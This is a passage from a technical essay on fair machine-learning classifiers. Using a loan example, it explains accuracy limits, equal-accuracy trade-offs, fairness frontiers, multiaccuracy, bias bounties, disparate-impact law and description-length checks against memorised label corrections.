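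In a false alarm documented by Ishida and colleagues, a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network, had a lower test error on the CIFAR-10 photographs than the minimum possible error they had estimated from CIFAR-10H. This happened for all four ways of dividing the pictures into two classes. They first suspected that the network had overfitted the test pictures. Its error rose when they replaced test pictures that duplicated training pictures, and rose further on a new test set, but it stayed below the estimated minimum. They settled on the explanation that the two sets of labels came from different tasks. The people who supplied the soft labels in CIFAR-10H saw only tiny, blurred versions of the pictures and were often unsure, whereas the original labels drew on the search terms used to find the pictures. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn from the same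 people's votes, its error was equal to the estimated minimum or slightly above it.

The same mismatch could affect one group more than another. If annotators had worse photographs or less detailed files for group B, their uncertainty would lower B's estimated limit. A classifier that had better information and memorised nothing would then seem to be memorising B's labels in particular.

Even with the right task and real annotators, the choice of estimator can determine whether a classifier exceeds the accuracy limit. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied texts that were each labelled for emotion by three or four people. With seven categories, the estimated optimal error ranged from 0.258 to 0.391 depending on the method, which puts the accuracy limit anywhere from 0.742 down to 0.609. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.70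 would be within the highest of these limits but well above the lowest.

Inoshita treats any classifier that beats the estimated optimum as a warning with three possible causes: a wrong estimate, leaked test labels, or a difference in how the optimum and the classifier were measured. Only leaked test labels resemble a correction table. Inoshita also estimates the optimum from one half of the annotators and scores the classifier with the other half, so that the same quirks do not influence both. The equivalent for a lender's list would be to estimate the limit from people who are not on it.

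An auditor can partly check an estimator without knowing the true optimum. FeeBee, which Ushio and colleagues use, adds random errors to the labels and tests whether the estimate changes as it should. For example, reversing each label in group B with probability 0.1 raises the optimal error from 0.20 to 0.26, but an estimator that treats every person's features as unique would give 0 both times. On six real data sets, isotonic regression and the simpler Platt scaling were usually among the best methods. Beta calibration, another standard method, did well on conference reviewing decisions, but its FeeBee error on pictures of clothing was more than 30 times that of isotonic regression.

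A second check uses held-out data. The held-out accuracy of any label-blind classifier is, apart from chance, a lower bound on the limit, so an estimate clearly below it must be too low. This check guards against the false alarms that a low estimate causes, but not against the misses that a high one causes, because a poor classifier's accuracy gives little indication of how much better the optimal one would be. Wang and colleagues found that the best fairness methods came close to the estimated maximum on two standard data sets, Adult and COMPAS. A good trained model may therefore be an adequate stand-in for the optimal classifier on data of that kind, though less so where many values are missing.

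## What equal accuracy costs under the limit

With stored corrections, a lender can equalise accuracy by raising it in group B. The accuracy limit rules this out, so if the classifier already predicts repayment in group B as well as the features allow, the lender can equalise accuracy only by making more mistakes about group A.

### The lowest optimum

Suppose both groups have the same accuracy, a, and write a*_A and a*_B for the optimal classifier's accuracy in each. The limit requires a ≤ a*_A and a ≤ a*_B, so

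a ≤ min(a*_A, a*_B).

In the loan example, the common accuracy is therefore at most 0.80, the optimum for group B. Because the groups are the same size, overall accuracy falls from 0.85 to 0.80, a loss of 100 correct predictions among the 2,000 applicants. The table with 100 stored corrections seemed to equalise accuracy while adding 100 correct predictions.

A lender who can use group membership can always reach this bound. Reversing all of the optimal classifier's predictions in a group changes the group's accuracy from a* to 1 − a*, and reversing a random share of them can give any value in between. With two labels, every group's optimum is at least 1/2, so the lowest optimum falls within this range for every group.

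The loss in overall accuracy is the average of each group's distance from the lowest optimum, weighted by the group's share of the population. The loss is greatest when the hardest group to predict is small. If group B made up 10% of applicants instead of half, equal accuracy would lower overall accuracy by 0.09, and if it made up 90%, by 0.01.

Dividing people into more groups can lower the bound further. Yang and colleagues treat each combination of sensitive features, such as race and sex, as a separate group. Suppose group B has equal numbers of women and men, and the optimal accuracy is 0.84 for women and 0.76 for men. If the lender must equalise accuracy across all combinations, accuracy in each can be at most 0.76. A finer division never raises the bound, because a group's optimum is an average of its subgroups' optima.

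### Who bears the extra errors

The simplest way to lower group A's accuracy is to reverse a random share, q, of its predictions. Accuracy is then 0.90(1 − q) + 0.10q, which equals 0.80 when q is 0.125. Of the 125 people whose predictions change, roughly 112 had been classified correctly.

This equalises accuracy but not the true and false positive rates. Group A's true positive rate falls from 0.933 to 0.825, still above group B's 0.75. Its false positive rate rises from 0.150 to 0.238, above group B's 0.167.

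Every method of lowering group A's accuracy to 0.80 costs the same 100 correct predictions, but different people bear the cost.

| Change in group A | Decisions changed | Repayers approved, of 600 | Defaulters approved, of 400 | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 560 | 60 | 0.933 | 0.150 |
| Reverse 12.5% of predictions | 125 | 495 | 95 | 0.825 | 0.238 |
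| Reject 20% of those approved | 124 | 448 | 48 | 0.747 | 0.120 |
| Approve a third of those rejected | 127 | 573 | 173 | 0.956 | 0.433 |

If the lender rejects a fifth of the group A applicants it would have approved, 112 people who would have repaid are denied loans. Group A's true positive rate then almost matches group B's, so the standard post-processing for equal opportunity, which withdraws 19.6% of group A's approvals, nearly equalises accuracy too. If the lender instead approves a third of the group A applicants it would have rejected, more people who would repay get loans, but so do 113 more who would default.

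Requiring equalised odds as well lowers the common accuracy further. Because the base rates differ, both requirements can hold only if the true positive rate equals one minus the false positive rate. The best label-blind classifier for group B that meets this condition approves one in thirteen of the people the optimal classifier rejects. Its accuracy is 10/13, or about 0.769, and group A's classifier has to be made less accurate to match its rates.

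### The optimal classifier under accuracy parity

Yang and colleagues derive the form of the most accurate classifier under several fairness measures, and believe they are the first to do so for equal accuracy. When the classifier can use group membership and both kinds of error cost the same, their formula simplifies to

predict 1 if k_g × (η(x, g) − 1/2) > 0, and 0 if it is negative.

Here k_g is a constant for each group, and the average of these constants, weighted by group size, is 1. The rule picks the likelier label if k_g is positive, as the ordinary optimal classifier does, and the less likely label if k_g is negative.

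In the loan example, a positive constant for group A gives an accuracy of 0.90 and a negative one gives 0.10, so an accuracy of 0.80 requires a constant of 0. The formula then equals zero for everyone in group A and doesn't determine whom the lender should approve. Yang and colleagues' theorem uses a single approval probability, α, for all such ties, but approving everyone in group A with the same probability gives an accuracy between 0.40 and 0.60. To reach 0.80, the probability has to depend on the credit file. One solution is to approve strong files with probability 0.875 and weak ones with probability 0.125, which is the same as reversing 12.5% of predictions at random.

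Group B's constant is then 2. That means a correct prediction there counts double, because each additional one also lets the lender make one more correct prediction in group A without breaking parity.

When the two kinds of error have different costs, those costs determine who loses out when accuracy is equalised. Suppose a bad loan costs the lender one and a half times as much as turning down a good one. The lender's cheapest way to equalise accuracy is then to reject people in group A whom it would otherwise have approved, about nine in ten of whom would have repaid.

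### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Equal accuracy is one extreme of a range of choices that Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe geometrically in *Algorithm Design*. They represent each classifier by a point whose coordinates are its error rates in the two groups. The feasible set contains the points that label-blind classifiers can reach with the available features. One point dominates another if its error rate is no higher in either group, the gap between its error rates is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is strictly smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the feasible points that no other feasible point dominates.

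In the loan example, the feasible set for a lender who can use group membership is a rectangle. Group A's error can be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90 and group B's anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80, independently of each other. The frontier is the line segment from (0.10, 0.20) to (0.20, 0.20).

| Procedure | Error, A | Error, B | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal classifier | 0.10 | 0.20 | On the frontier |
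| Random reversal in group A | 0.20 | 0.20 | On the frontier, with no gap |
| Approve everyone | 0.40 | 0.60 | Feasible, but dominated |
| 100 stored corrections | 0.10 | 0.10 | Outside the feasible set |
| 300 stored corrections | 0 | 0 | Outside the feasible set |

Group B's error is 0.20 everywhere on this frontier, so a lender who moves along it to narrow the gap makes group A worse off without helping group B. Whether to do so depends on how much the gap itself matters. One kind of preference that Liang and colleagues consider puts fixed weights on each group's error and on the gap. Equal accuracy is then the best choice if the gap has more weight than group A's error, and the optimal classifier is best if the gap has less. A compromise is never strictly better than both, because each step along the line raises group A's error by as much as it reduces the gap.

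The frontier changes if the lender cannot use group membership, because it must then treat strong files alike in both groups. If it approves a share p of them and no weak files, accuracy is 0.40 + 0.50p in group A and 0.60 + 0.20p in group B. These are equal when p is 2/3, at an accuracy of 0.733. Approving some weak files would lower the common accuracy further. Equality now reduces accuracy in group B too, from 0.80 under the optimal classifier.

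Liang and colleagues show that accepting more error in both groups to narrow the gap can be the best choice, under some of the preferences they consider, if and only if the features are group-skewed. Features are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error both at the point that is best for A and at the point that is best for B, though the errors may be equal at one of the two points. The features in the loan example are group-skewed because one classifier is best for both groups and is more accurate for A.

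In the earlier population, 90% of group A and 30% of group B have positive labels, and everyone has the same features. This population is not group-skewed, because predicting "positive" for everyone favours A and predicting "negative" for everyone favours B. Replacing the first rule with a coin toss equalises accuracy and raises group B's from 0.30 to 0.50, so equality helps the worse-off group. Allowing the rule to use group membership would raise the common accuracy to 0.70. Liang and colleagues prove that when features are not group-skewed, and each group's best point favours that group, banning the use of group membership is worse under every preference they consider.

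The paper takes no position on which preference is right. It cites an experiment on dividing money in which 31% of participants chose more equal allocations that left everyone worse off, so accepting a loss for the sake of equality is a minority preference but not a rare one.

### Testing whether a classifier is on the frontier

Liu and Molinari developed statistical tests for the frontier, which nobody can observe exactly in real data. Their method uses the convexity of the feasible set, meaning that the set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. A convex set can be described by its support function, which gives the largest value of q · e among the set's points e for every direction q. A point is in the set only if its own value of q · e does not exceed that maximum in any direction.

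In the direction (−1, 0), this is the accuracy limit for group A, and in the direction (0, −1), it is the limit for group B. Other directions can rule out tables that meet both limits. In the population where everyone has the same features, every rule that ignores group membership satisfies e_A + 2e_B = 1.5. Storing corrections for 80 of group B's 140 errors gave error rates of 0.10 for group A and 0.30 for group B, which meet both accuracy limits. But e_A + 2e_B is then 0.70, so the table is far outside the feasible set.

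Liu and Molinari designed their test to answer a different question, whether a firm could replace its algorithm with a less discriminatory one that is at least as accurate. The test assumes the algorithm works from the features. A correction table violates this assumption, so an auditor would have to rule one out before using the test to look for better alternatives. In the 2025 version of their paper, they re-evaluated algorithms that hospitals use to manage care and found alternatives that were fairer and more accurate.

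Lenders usually don't know whether the people they rejected would have repaid. The loan example avoids this problem because the lender gave everyone a loan. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend the method to data where these outcomes are missing. When fairness means equal selection rates, they can sometimes show that an algorithm is off the frontier whatever the missing outcomes were. They then construct a single alternative that makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap in selection rates.

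### Limits set by the data and by the model

A fair classifier can be less accurate than the best unconstrained classifier because the data make some loss of accuracy unavoidable under the fairness constraint, or because the developer built a poor model. Wang and colleagues call the first aleatoric discrimination and the second epistemic discrimination. The boundary between the two is the highest accuracy that any classifier can achieve under the constraint.

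In the loan example, the maximum accuracy is 0.85 without a constraint and 0.80 with equal accuracy. If a model had an accuracy of 0.77 in both groups, better modelling could add 0.03, but the equal-accuracy constraint would rule out the further 0.05 needed to reach 0.85. The full correction table would have an epistemic gap of −0.20 on the list, which is impossible for a classifier that works from the same features.

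Wang and colleagues cite a survey that found nearly 400 methods for making classifiers fairer. Since the best ones already came close to the maximum on Adult and COMPAS, they see little to gain from testing new methods on such data. Their algorithm approaches the maximum from above, so any error in its estimate means there is less room for improvement than they measured.

The aleatoric part of the problem depends on which features someone has collected, although the word suggests pure chance. When one group has many more missing values than another, Wang and colleagues recommend collecting data for that group before trying a more complex model.

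### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

Than attributes disparity to three sources: the task, learning from a finite sample, and a limited class of models. The first theorem concerns any decision rule that works from features, when even the best rule makes errors in some group b. Write ε for the error rate outside b divided by the error rate in b, and p_b for the share of people in b. If ε is at most 1, the theorem gives

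overall error ≥ ε × (lowest possible error in b),

and if ε is greater than 1, the right-hand side is multiplied by 1 − p_b. With equal error rates, ε is 1. Taking b to be group B in the loan example, overall error must then be at least 0.20, which is the lowest-optimum bound again.

The theorem is weaker when error rates are unequal. For the base classifier, ε is 0.5 and the bound is 0.10, although its actual error is 0.15. Averaging the two groups' errors gives a stronger result in one line:

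overall error ≥ (p_b + (1 − p_b)ε) × (lowest possible error in b).

This gives exactly 0.15. What the theorem adds is generality, because it holds for any non-negative cost, including costs in regression or ranking.

Requiring equal accuracy lowers accuracy because the optimal accuracy differs between groups, not because outcomes are uncertain. If the optimal accuracy were 0.80 in both groups, the optimal classifier would already satisfy the requirement. Than's conclusion that any decision rule is "either bad or unfair" is therefore too strong.

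The second theorem covers tasks where a perfect rule exists but the developer has only a finite sample. It uses the same ratio, except that the denominator cannot fall below a chosen floor, c. For any learning method, there is a population in which the expected ratio is at least 1/4 or arbitrarily close to it. This does not rule out equality, because a ratio of 1 means the two error rates are equal when both are above the floor. Tossing a coin for everybody, for example, would satisfy the bound and treat both groups alike. The theorem shows that a finite sample cannot guarantee low error in every population, which is much weaker than showing that inequality is unavoidable.

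Than also argues that strict fairness may require exponentially many samples. This conclusion comes from assuming that the floor shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. But the floor is only used to measure the ratio, and the worst-case error that Than bounds does not depend on it.

The third theorem repeats the first inequality for a restricted class of models, using the lowest error that any model in the class can achieve. In the earlier example about levels of debt, the best single cut-off had an accuracy of 0.66 and the best rule had an accuracy of 0.84. If another group's optimum were 0.80, a lender restricted to single cut-offs could equalise accuracy only at 0.66, while a lender with a more flexible model could do so at 0.80.

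### The levelling-down objection

In the loan example, equal accuracy leaves group B exactly as it was and makes 100 more people in group A receive a wrong decision. Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness research has drifted into it by measuring only the differences between groups and not how well each group does. They give four reasons to reject it:

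- It harms people in the better-off group for no purpose where good performance has value in itself, as in medicine.
- It shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, which weakens solidarity and can add to stigma.
- It leaves the inequalities that equality law is meant to address as they were.
- Many theories of justice reject it, including those that give priority to the worst off and those that require everyone to have enough.

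They consider possible justifications, such as levelling down as a means of social change, but find that fairness researchers rarely collect the evidence to support them.

Levelling down is also a practical risk. Meta adopted a system under a legal settlement to even out which groups see ads for opportunities such as jobs. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the differences the settlement measured but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads, which the settlement's measures did not prevent.

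The objection assumes that accuracy benefits the people being classified. That is plausible for a medical diagnosis but less so for a loan. If the lender equalises accuracy by approving a third of group A's rejected applicants, the group receives 127 more loans, and much of the harm falls on the lender. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves warn that accuracy is often the wrong measure, because a test that never detects a rare cancer can be more than 99% accurate.

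*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests equalising outcomes only if no group ends up worse off than it would be without a fairness requirement. Applied to accuracy, this safeguard guarantees group A at least 0.90, but the accuracy limit holds group B to 0.80 or less, so no classifier can equalise the two. Whenever the base classifier is optimal and the groups' optima differ, the lender has to give up equal accuracy, the guarantee or the accuracy limit.

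### Alternatives to levelling down

The easiest option is to give up exact equality. If the lender can leave a gap of t, up to 0.10, group A's accuracy can be 0.80 + t and overall accuracy 0.80 + t/2. A gap of 0.05 means reversing 6.25% of group A's predictions instead of 12.5%, for an overall accuracy of 0.825. Yang and colleagues' theorem also allows a tolerance, but they measure each group's distance from the overall error rate, so with two groups of equal size, a gap of 0.05 corresponds to a tolerance of 0.025. The calculation doesn't show where to set the tolerance, because reducing the gap by a given amount always lowers overall accuracy by half that amount.

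Another approach is to improve results for the worst-off group and let others do better where they can. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes a version that maximises the lowest group accuracy, then rules out any choice that wastes accuracy in another group. In the loan example, this selects the optimal classifier and leaves the gap at 0.10. If a model were only 0.70 accurate in group B, however, the lender would have to raise that to 0.80 under the same principle, which the accuracy limit permits.

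Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer minimum rates, chosen for the harm that matters in each case. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) explains that maximising the lowest accuracy treats inaccuracy as the only harm, whereas a minimum rate can apply to missed diagnoses or rejected applicants. Suppose the lender must approve at least 80% of creditworthy applicants in each group. Group A already meets this minimum. In group B, the lender would have to approve a random fifth of the people it now rejects, or 120 people, of whom 20 would repay and 100 would default. Accuracy in group B would fall from 0.80 to 0.72. In cancer screening, many false alarms may be acceptable if more tumours are found, but in lending, the extra defaults could hurt the borrowers as well as the lender.

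Better features avoid the trade-off by raising the limit. With the rent records, the optimum for group B is 0.90, so the lender can equalise accuracy at 0.90 without adding any errors. Without a fairness requirement, the records would add 100 correct predictions among 2,000 applicants, raising overall accuracy from 0.85 to 0.90. For a lender that must equalise accuracy, they add 200, because accuracy starts at 0.80. The requirement thus doubles the lender's gain from the records, which supports Hardt and colleagues' argument that the accuracy lost to a fairness requirement encourages better data collection.

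The new information has to help the group with the lowest optimum. If rent records existed only for group A and raised its optimum to 0.95, the common accuracy would still be at most 0.80, and the loss in overall accuracy from requiring equality would rise from 0.05 to 0.075.

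## Other ways to rule out memorised corrections

An auditor must know the optimal classifier's accuracy to apply the accuracy limit. Other remedies don't require this. They restrict what information a correction may use, or test the correction on people whose labels it could not have stored.

| Remedy | What it forbids | What it still allows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the inputs | Corrections based on anything except the old prediction and the group | Labels that the base classifier itself has memorised | Lost accuracy when the old prediction leaves out useful information |
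| Judge on held-out data | Credit for improvements that don't reach new people | Stored labels, if results for new people are good anyway | Many new labelled cases from every group |
| Require a reasonable projection | Alternatives that only look better on data already seen | Anything a court finds plausible | Less predictable rulings |
| Limit the description length | Corrections that take many bits to write down | Short rules based on an input that gives away the label | Some good but complex corrections |

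### Restricting the inputs

Hardt and colleagues use the term "derived predictor" for a rule that, like their standard post-processing, uses only the old prediction and the group. Their post-processing consists of four approval probabilities, so it cannot store a correction for an individual applicant.

This also limits the error rates that a rule can reach. Each rule corresponds to a point (false positive rate, true positive rate), and Hardt and colleagues prove that the reachable points for a group fill a quadrilateral. In group B, its corners are (0, 0) for rejecting everyone, (1, 1) for approving everyone, (0.167, 0.75) for the base classifier and (0.833, 0.25) for the base classifier reversed. The full correction table is at (0, 1), far outside the quadrilateral.

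The protection weakens if the old prediction is a graded score, because the definition then allows any function of score and group. If the score has enough decimal places that no two applicants share one, a "derived" rule can use it to identify each person and look up their label. Allowing only cut-offs on the score prevents this. The definition offers no protection if the base classifier has already memorised the labels.

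Using a derived predictor can greatly reduce accuracy. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a population in which half of the labels are positive and both group membership and a single yes-or-no feature predict the label well. Suppose group membership matches the label for 95% of people and the feature matches it for 90%, independently of group once the label is fixed. The optimal classifier follows group membership and ignores the feature, so its prediction adds no information beyond group membership. A derived predictor must then treat everyone in a group alike, and equalised odds requires it to treat both groups alike too, so its accuracy is 0.50. Predicting from the feature alone would satisfy equalised odds with an accuracy of 0.90.

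Starting from the exact probabilities η would avoid this loss, but Woodworth and colleagues show that the problem returns when the developer can only use a restricted class of models. They recommend training on half the data with an approximate fairness constraint, then post-processing with the other half.

### Flipping individual predictions

A developer can also choose which individuals' predictions to change without memorising their labels. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, treat the choice as a knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable items into a bag that can hold only so much weight. Each item is one person's prediction. Its value is the amount by which reversing it reduces the disparity, and its weight is the expected loss of accuracy. If pᵢ is the probability that person i has a positive label, reversing the optimal prediction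 has the weight

|2pᵢ − 1|.

The capacity of the bag is the loss of accuracy the developer will accept, multiplied by the number of people.

Suppose the lender wants statistical parity. Rejecting someone from group A with a strong file has a weight of 0.81, and approving someone from group B with a weak file has a weight of 0.67. Either change narrows the gap in selection rates by 0.001. The solution with the lowest total weight is therefore to approve 220 people from group B with weak files, which lowers expected accuracy from 0.85 to 0.777.

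If the lender used recorded outcomes instead of probabilities, reversing a wrong prediction would have a weight of −1, because it would add a correct one. The method would then start by reversing the base classifier's useful mistakes, which would rebuild part of the correction table. To prevent this, Dai and colleagues use probabilities, and they estimate each person's probability with a model trained on the other four fifths of the data so that the person's own label doesn't influence it.

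For statistical parity, the lightest items in a group are the people whose probabilities are closest to 1/2. Choosing them amounts to moving the group's cut-off, so the lender can apply the same rule to new applicants. Dai and colleagues removed the whole difference in selection rates on the German Credit and Heritage Health data sets, which lowered estimated accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On the Adult data set, the drop was slightly more than two points. These figures depend on how accurate the estimated probabilities are, but replacing the logistic regression that produced them with boosted decision trees made no notable difference.

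### Corrections that carry over to new people

Labels can show where a classifier goes wrong as well as whom it got wrong. In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) learn corrections as functions of people's features. A score f is multiaccurate for a collection C of tests if, for every test c in C,

E[c(x) × (f(x) − y)] ≤ α,

where y is the true label and α a small tolerance. If c is 1 for members of some subgroup and 0 for everyone else, the condition says that the scores are not too high on average in that subgroup. Including −c as a test ensures that they are not too low either.

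The choice of tests matters. In the loan example, the base classifier approves 400 people in group B, and 400 people in the group repay. A test of group B as a whole detects no bias, although 200 predictions are wrong. At the other extreme, a separate test for every account number would require a correct prediction for each person, which the correction table would supply. Kim and colleagues use tests that a simple learning method can discover from a modest sample.

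Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Form three sets: everyone, the people with a positive initial prediction, and the people with a negative one.
2. Take a fresh batch of labelled cases. In each set, fit a simple model h that predicts, from the features, how far the current score is above or below the label.
3. Choose the set in which h agrees best with the actual errors. If the agreement is no greater than α, stop.
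4. Otherwise, lower the scores in that set where h is positive, raise them where h is negative, and return to step 2.

The fresh batch is the main safeguard, because a pattern that exists only in one batch will not appear in the next. Kim and colleagues also prove how many cases are enough, and richer tests require more. They warn that a flexible enough model h will eventually fit noise.

Suppose the lender scores each applicant by the repayment rate for that person's group and type of file. If the algorithm has only the files, it finds nothing to correct. If it also has the rent records, it finds that people in group B with a strong file and a poor rent record have a score of 0.75 but a repayment rate of only 0.25. It lowers their scores below 0.5, raises those of people with weak files and good rent records, and brings group B's accuracy to 0.90. These corrections also apply to new applicants,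 unlike those in the correction table, which used the same kind of labels.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a network that classifies faces as male or female. They used two photo collections, LFW+a and the smaller, more balanced PPB, and compared their method with retraining the network's last two layers. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Photographs | Original | After correction | After retraining |
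|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a, everyone | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| LFW+a, women | 23.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| LFW+a, men | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| PPB, everyone | 9.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| PPB, dark-skinned women | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| PPB, men | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The PPB result needed only 855 labelled photographs and no information about skin colour, but men's error rates rose in both collections. Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" guarantee, which still allows a subgroup's error rate to triple, plus a further tolerance. They consider this bound very pessimistic. Retraining did better overall in both collections, but it requires access to the network's internals.

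### Bias bounties

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a way for members of the public to propose corrections to a classifier. Each participant submits a pair (g, h), where g is a rule that picks out a subgroup by its features and h is a model that should do better than the current classifier on that subgroup. If the organiser accepts the pair, the new classifier uses h for people in the subgroup and the old classifier for everyone else. Requiring a better model as well as a subgroup excludes complaints about groups whose outcomes are simply hard to predict.

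If the subgroup makes up a share μ of the population and h lowers its error rate by Δ, overall error falls by μΔ. In the loan example, one submission could cover everyone in group B whose file and rent record support opposite predictions, and predict from the rent record. This would affect 8% of applicants and lower their error rate by 0.625, so overall accuracy would rise by 0.05. The lender could also submit its correction table, with 300 account numbers as the subgroup. No held-out applicants would be in that subgroup, so μΔ would be 0 and the organiser would reject the submission.

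When thousands of submissions are checked against the same held-out data, participants can learn from each answer and gradually fit the held-out cases. Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore reveal only whether they accept a submission, and limit the number of acceptances to 2/ε, where ε is the smallest improvement they want to be sure of detecting. They accept a pair if its measured improvement is at least 3ε/4. With ε = 0.05 and 1,000 submissions, participants receive at most 40 acceptances, and the answers together contain at most about 400 bits of information about the held-out data.

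The guarantee still needs a lot of data. Their theorem asks for about

65 × ln(2U/δ) / ε³

held-out cases for U submissions and a failure probability of δ. For 1,000 submissions, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is about 5.5 million, compared with about 47,000 for checking a single submission fixed in advance. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that adding random noise to the checks would reduce the requirement, in this case by a factor of between four and five.

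Every accepted pair reduces error by at least ε/2, so the process must end, either with a nearly optimal classifier or with one that no participant can improve. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes this as guaranteed convergence to the optimal classifier, which leaves out the second possibility. It also reports the concern that a company running its own bounty has a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on the results.

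Bias bounties try to make each group's predictions as accurate as the features allow, not equally accurate across groups, so without the rent records the lender's gap would stay at 0.10. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot correct for missing features or unrepresentative data. But they argue that if many participants fail to reduce a group's error rate, the organisation has evidence that it should collect better data about that group.

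### Reasonable projections in court

A court may have no held-out data, because both sides have seen everything. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe the three steps of an American disparate-impact case, which challenges a neutral-looking practice for its unequal effects. They use employment law as their example:

1. The plaintiff shows that the practice produces unequal outcomes for a protected group.
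2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need without undue hardship.

If the alternative is an algorithm, the plaintiff has an incentive to fit it to the available data. Laufer and colleagues calculate what is possible for someone who can see the labels. On the loan list, such a person could start from the true labels, reject 200 people in group A who repaid, and offer a rule with equal selection rates and an accuracy of 0.90. The lender's classifier has an accuracy of 0.85 and a selection-rate gap of 0.22, so it would appear worse on both measures. But the best label-blind rule with equal selection rates has an accuracy of only 0.777.

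Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its expected future performance. An alternative qualifies if a court can reasonably project that it will be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller difference in selection rates.

Model complexity is central to projecting how a model will perform on new data. If both models are decision trees of the same depth, for example, the court can usually compare their measured performance, because nothing else distinguishes them. If the firm uses logistic regression and the plaintiff offers a large neural network, the network's better results on old data are weak evidence, since it could have memorised the data. Laufer and colleagues leave such comparisons to case-by-case judgment. They also acknowledge research showing that very large models sometimes generalise well, so complexity alone should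 not disqualify an alternative.

The court must also decide which data to use. Suppose two models look equally good during development and the firm picks one at random. Data collected after deployment may then make the other look better, and a plaintiff could present it as the alternative the firm should have chosen. Laufer and colleagues would use only the earlier data to decide whether the firm did wrong or to deter bad practice, and all the data to decide what the firm should do next.

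A firm can look for alternative models before deployment, when it can still set data aside. Laufer and colleagues retrained random forests on up to 100 resampled versions of the Adult data and chose the one with the smallest disparity on separate evaluation data. On average, this lowered the disparity on a further test set without reducing the model's usefulness. Plaintiffs rarely have the means for such a search. Cen and colleagues propose training as few as seven small models and extrapolating to the best trade-off a large model could achieve. Plaintiffs could then estimate whether an alternative exists without building it, but the method has been tested only on synthetic data.

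American federal agencies cut back disparate-impact enforcement in 2026. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported the Transportation Department's decision in June, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported the Education Department's in July. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a similar final rule for health programmes. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has submitted a proposal to withdraw its guidelines for White House review.

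In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed or narrowed three protections in the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Rouzer (2026) announced a lawsuit against the change on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that the bureau faces two. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general said in September they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections. Agencies cannot repeal statutes, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. What counts as a valid alternative therefore remains an open question in private and state cases.

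### Limiting the description length

Laufer and colleagues leave "complexity" to a court's judgment, but it also has a mathematical definition. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A correction's complexity is the length of the shortest program that turns the base classifier's predictions into the corrected ones, given the applicants' features and account numbers.

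The full correction table has to identify 100 errors among 1,000 people in group A and 200 among 1,000 in group B. The number of bits needed to single out one such combination is

log₂ C(1000, 100) + log₂ C(1000, 200) ≈ 464 + 717 ≈ 1,180,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. A new cut-off for each group, to three decimal places, takes about 20 bits. The four probabilities of a derived predictor take about 40. The rent-record correction is also short, because it amounts to "in group B, follow the rent record".

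A cleverer encoding would not shorten the list of errors much. Epstein (2022), in *On the Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Classifiers*, proves that the simplest classifier that fits every label has an average complexity at least as great as the entropy of the labels given the features. This entropy is the information about the labels that the features don't provide. For the loan applicants, it is about 1,183 bits, almost exactly the length of the list.

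A short description limits overfitting because few rules have one. At most 2ᵏ programs fit within a budget of k bits, so even a lender that searches all of them has limited scope to fit chance patterns. Combining this count with Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% guarantee that no rule within the budget exceeds the accuracy limit in a group of n people by more than

√((k ln 2 + ln 20) / (2n)).

With 40 bits, this margin is 0.124 for a group of 1,000 people and 0.039 for a group of 10,000. With 1,180 bits and a group of 1,000, it is 0.64, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

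The definition is hard to apply directly, because no general method can compute the shortest program. An auditor could instead set a length limit in an agreed programming language and require the lender to supply a correction that fits. The limit should cover only what the correction adds to the base classifier, since otherwise the auditor would have to reject every large model. The base classifier must be fixed before anyone sees the labels on the list, so that the lender can't hide the table in it. A lender could still cheat with a short rule if an input reveals the labels. For example, if the lender gave even account numbers to exactly those who had repaid, "approve even numbers" would reproduce all the labels.

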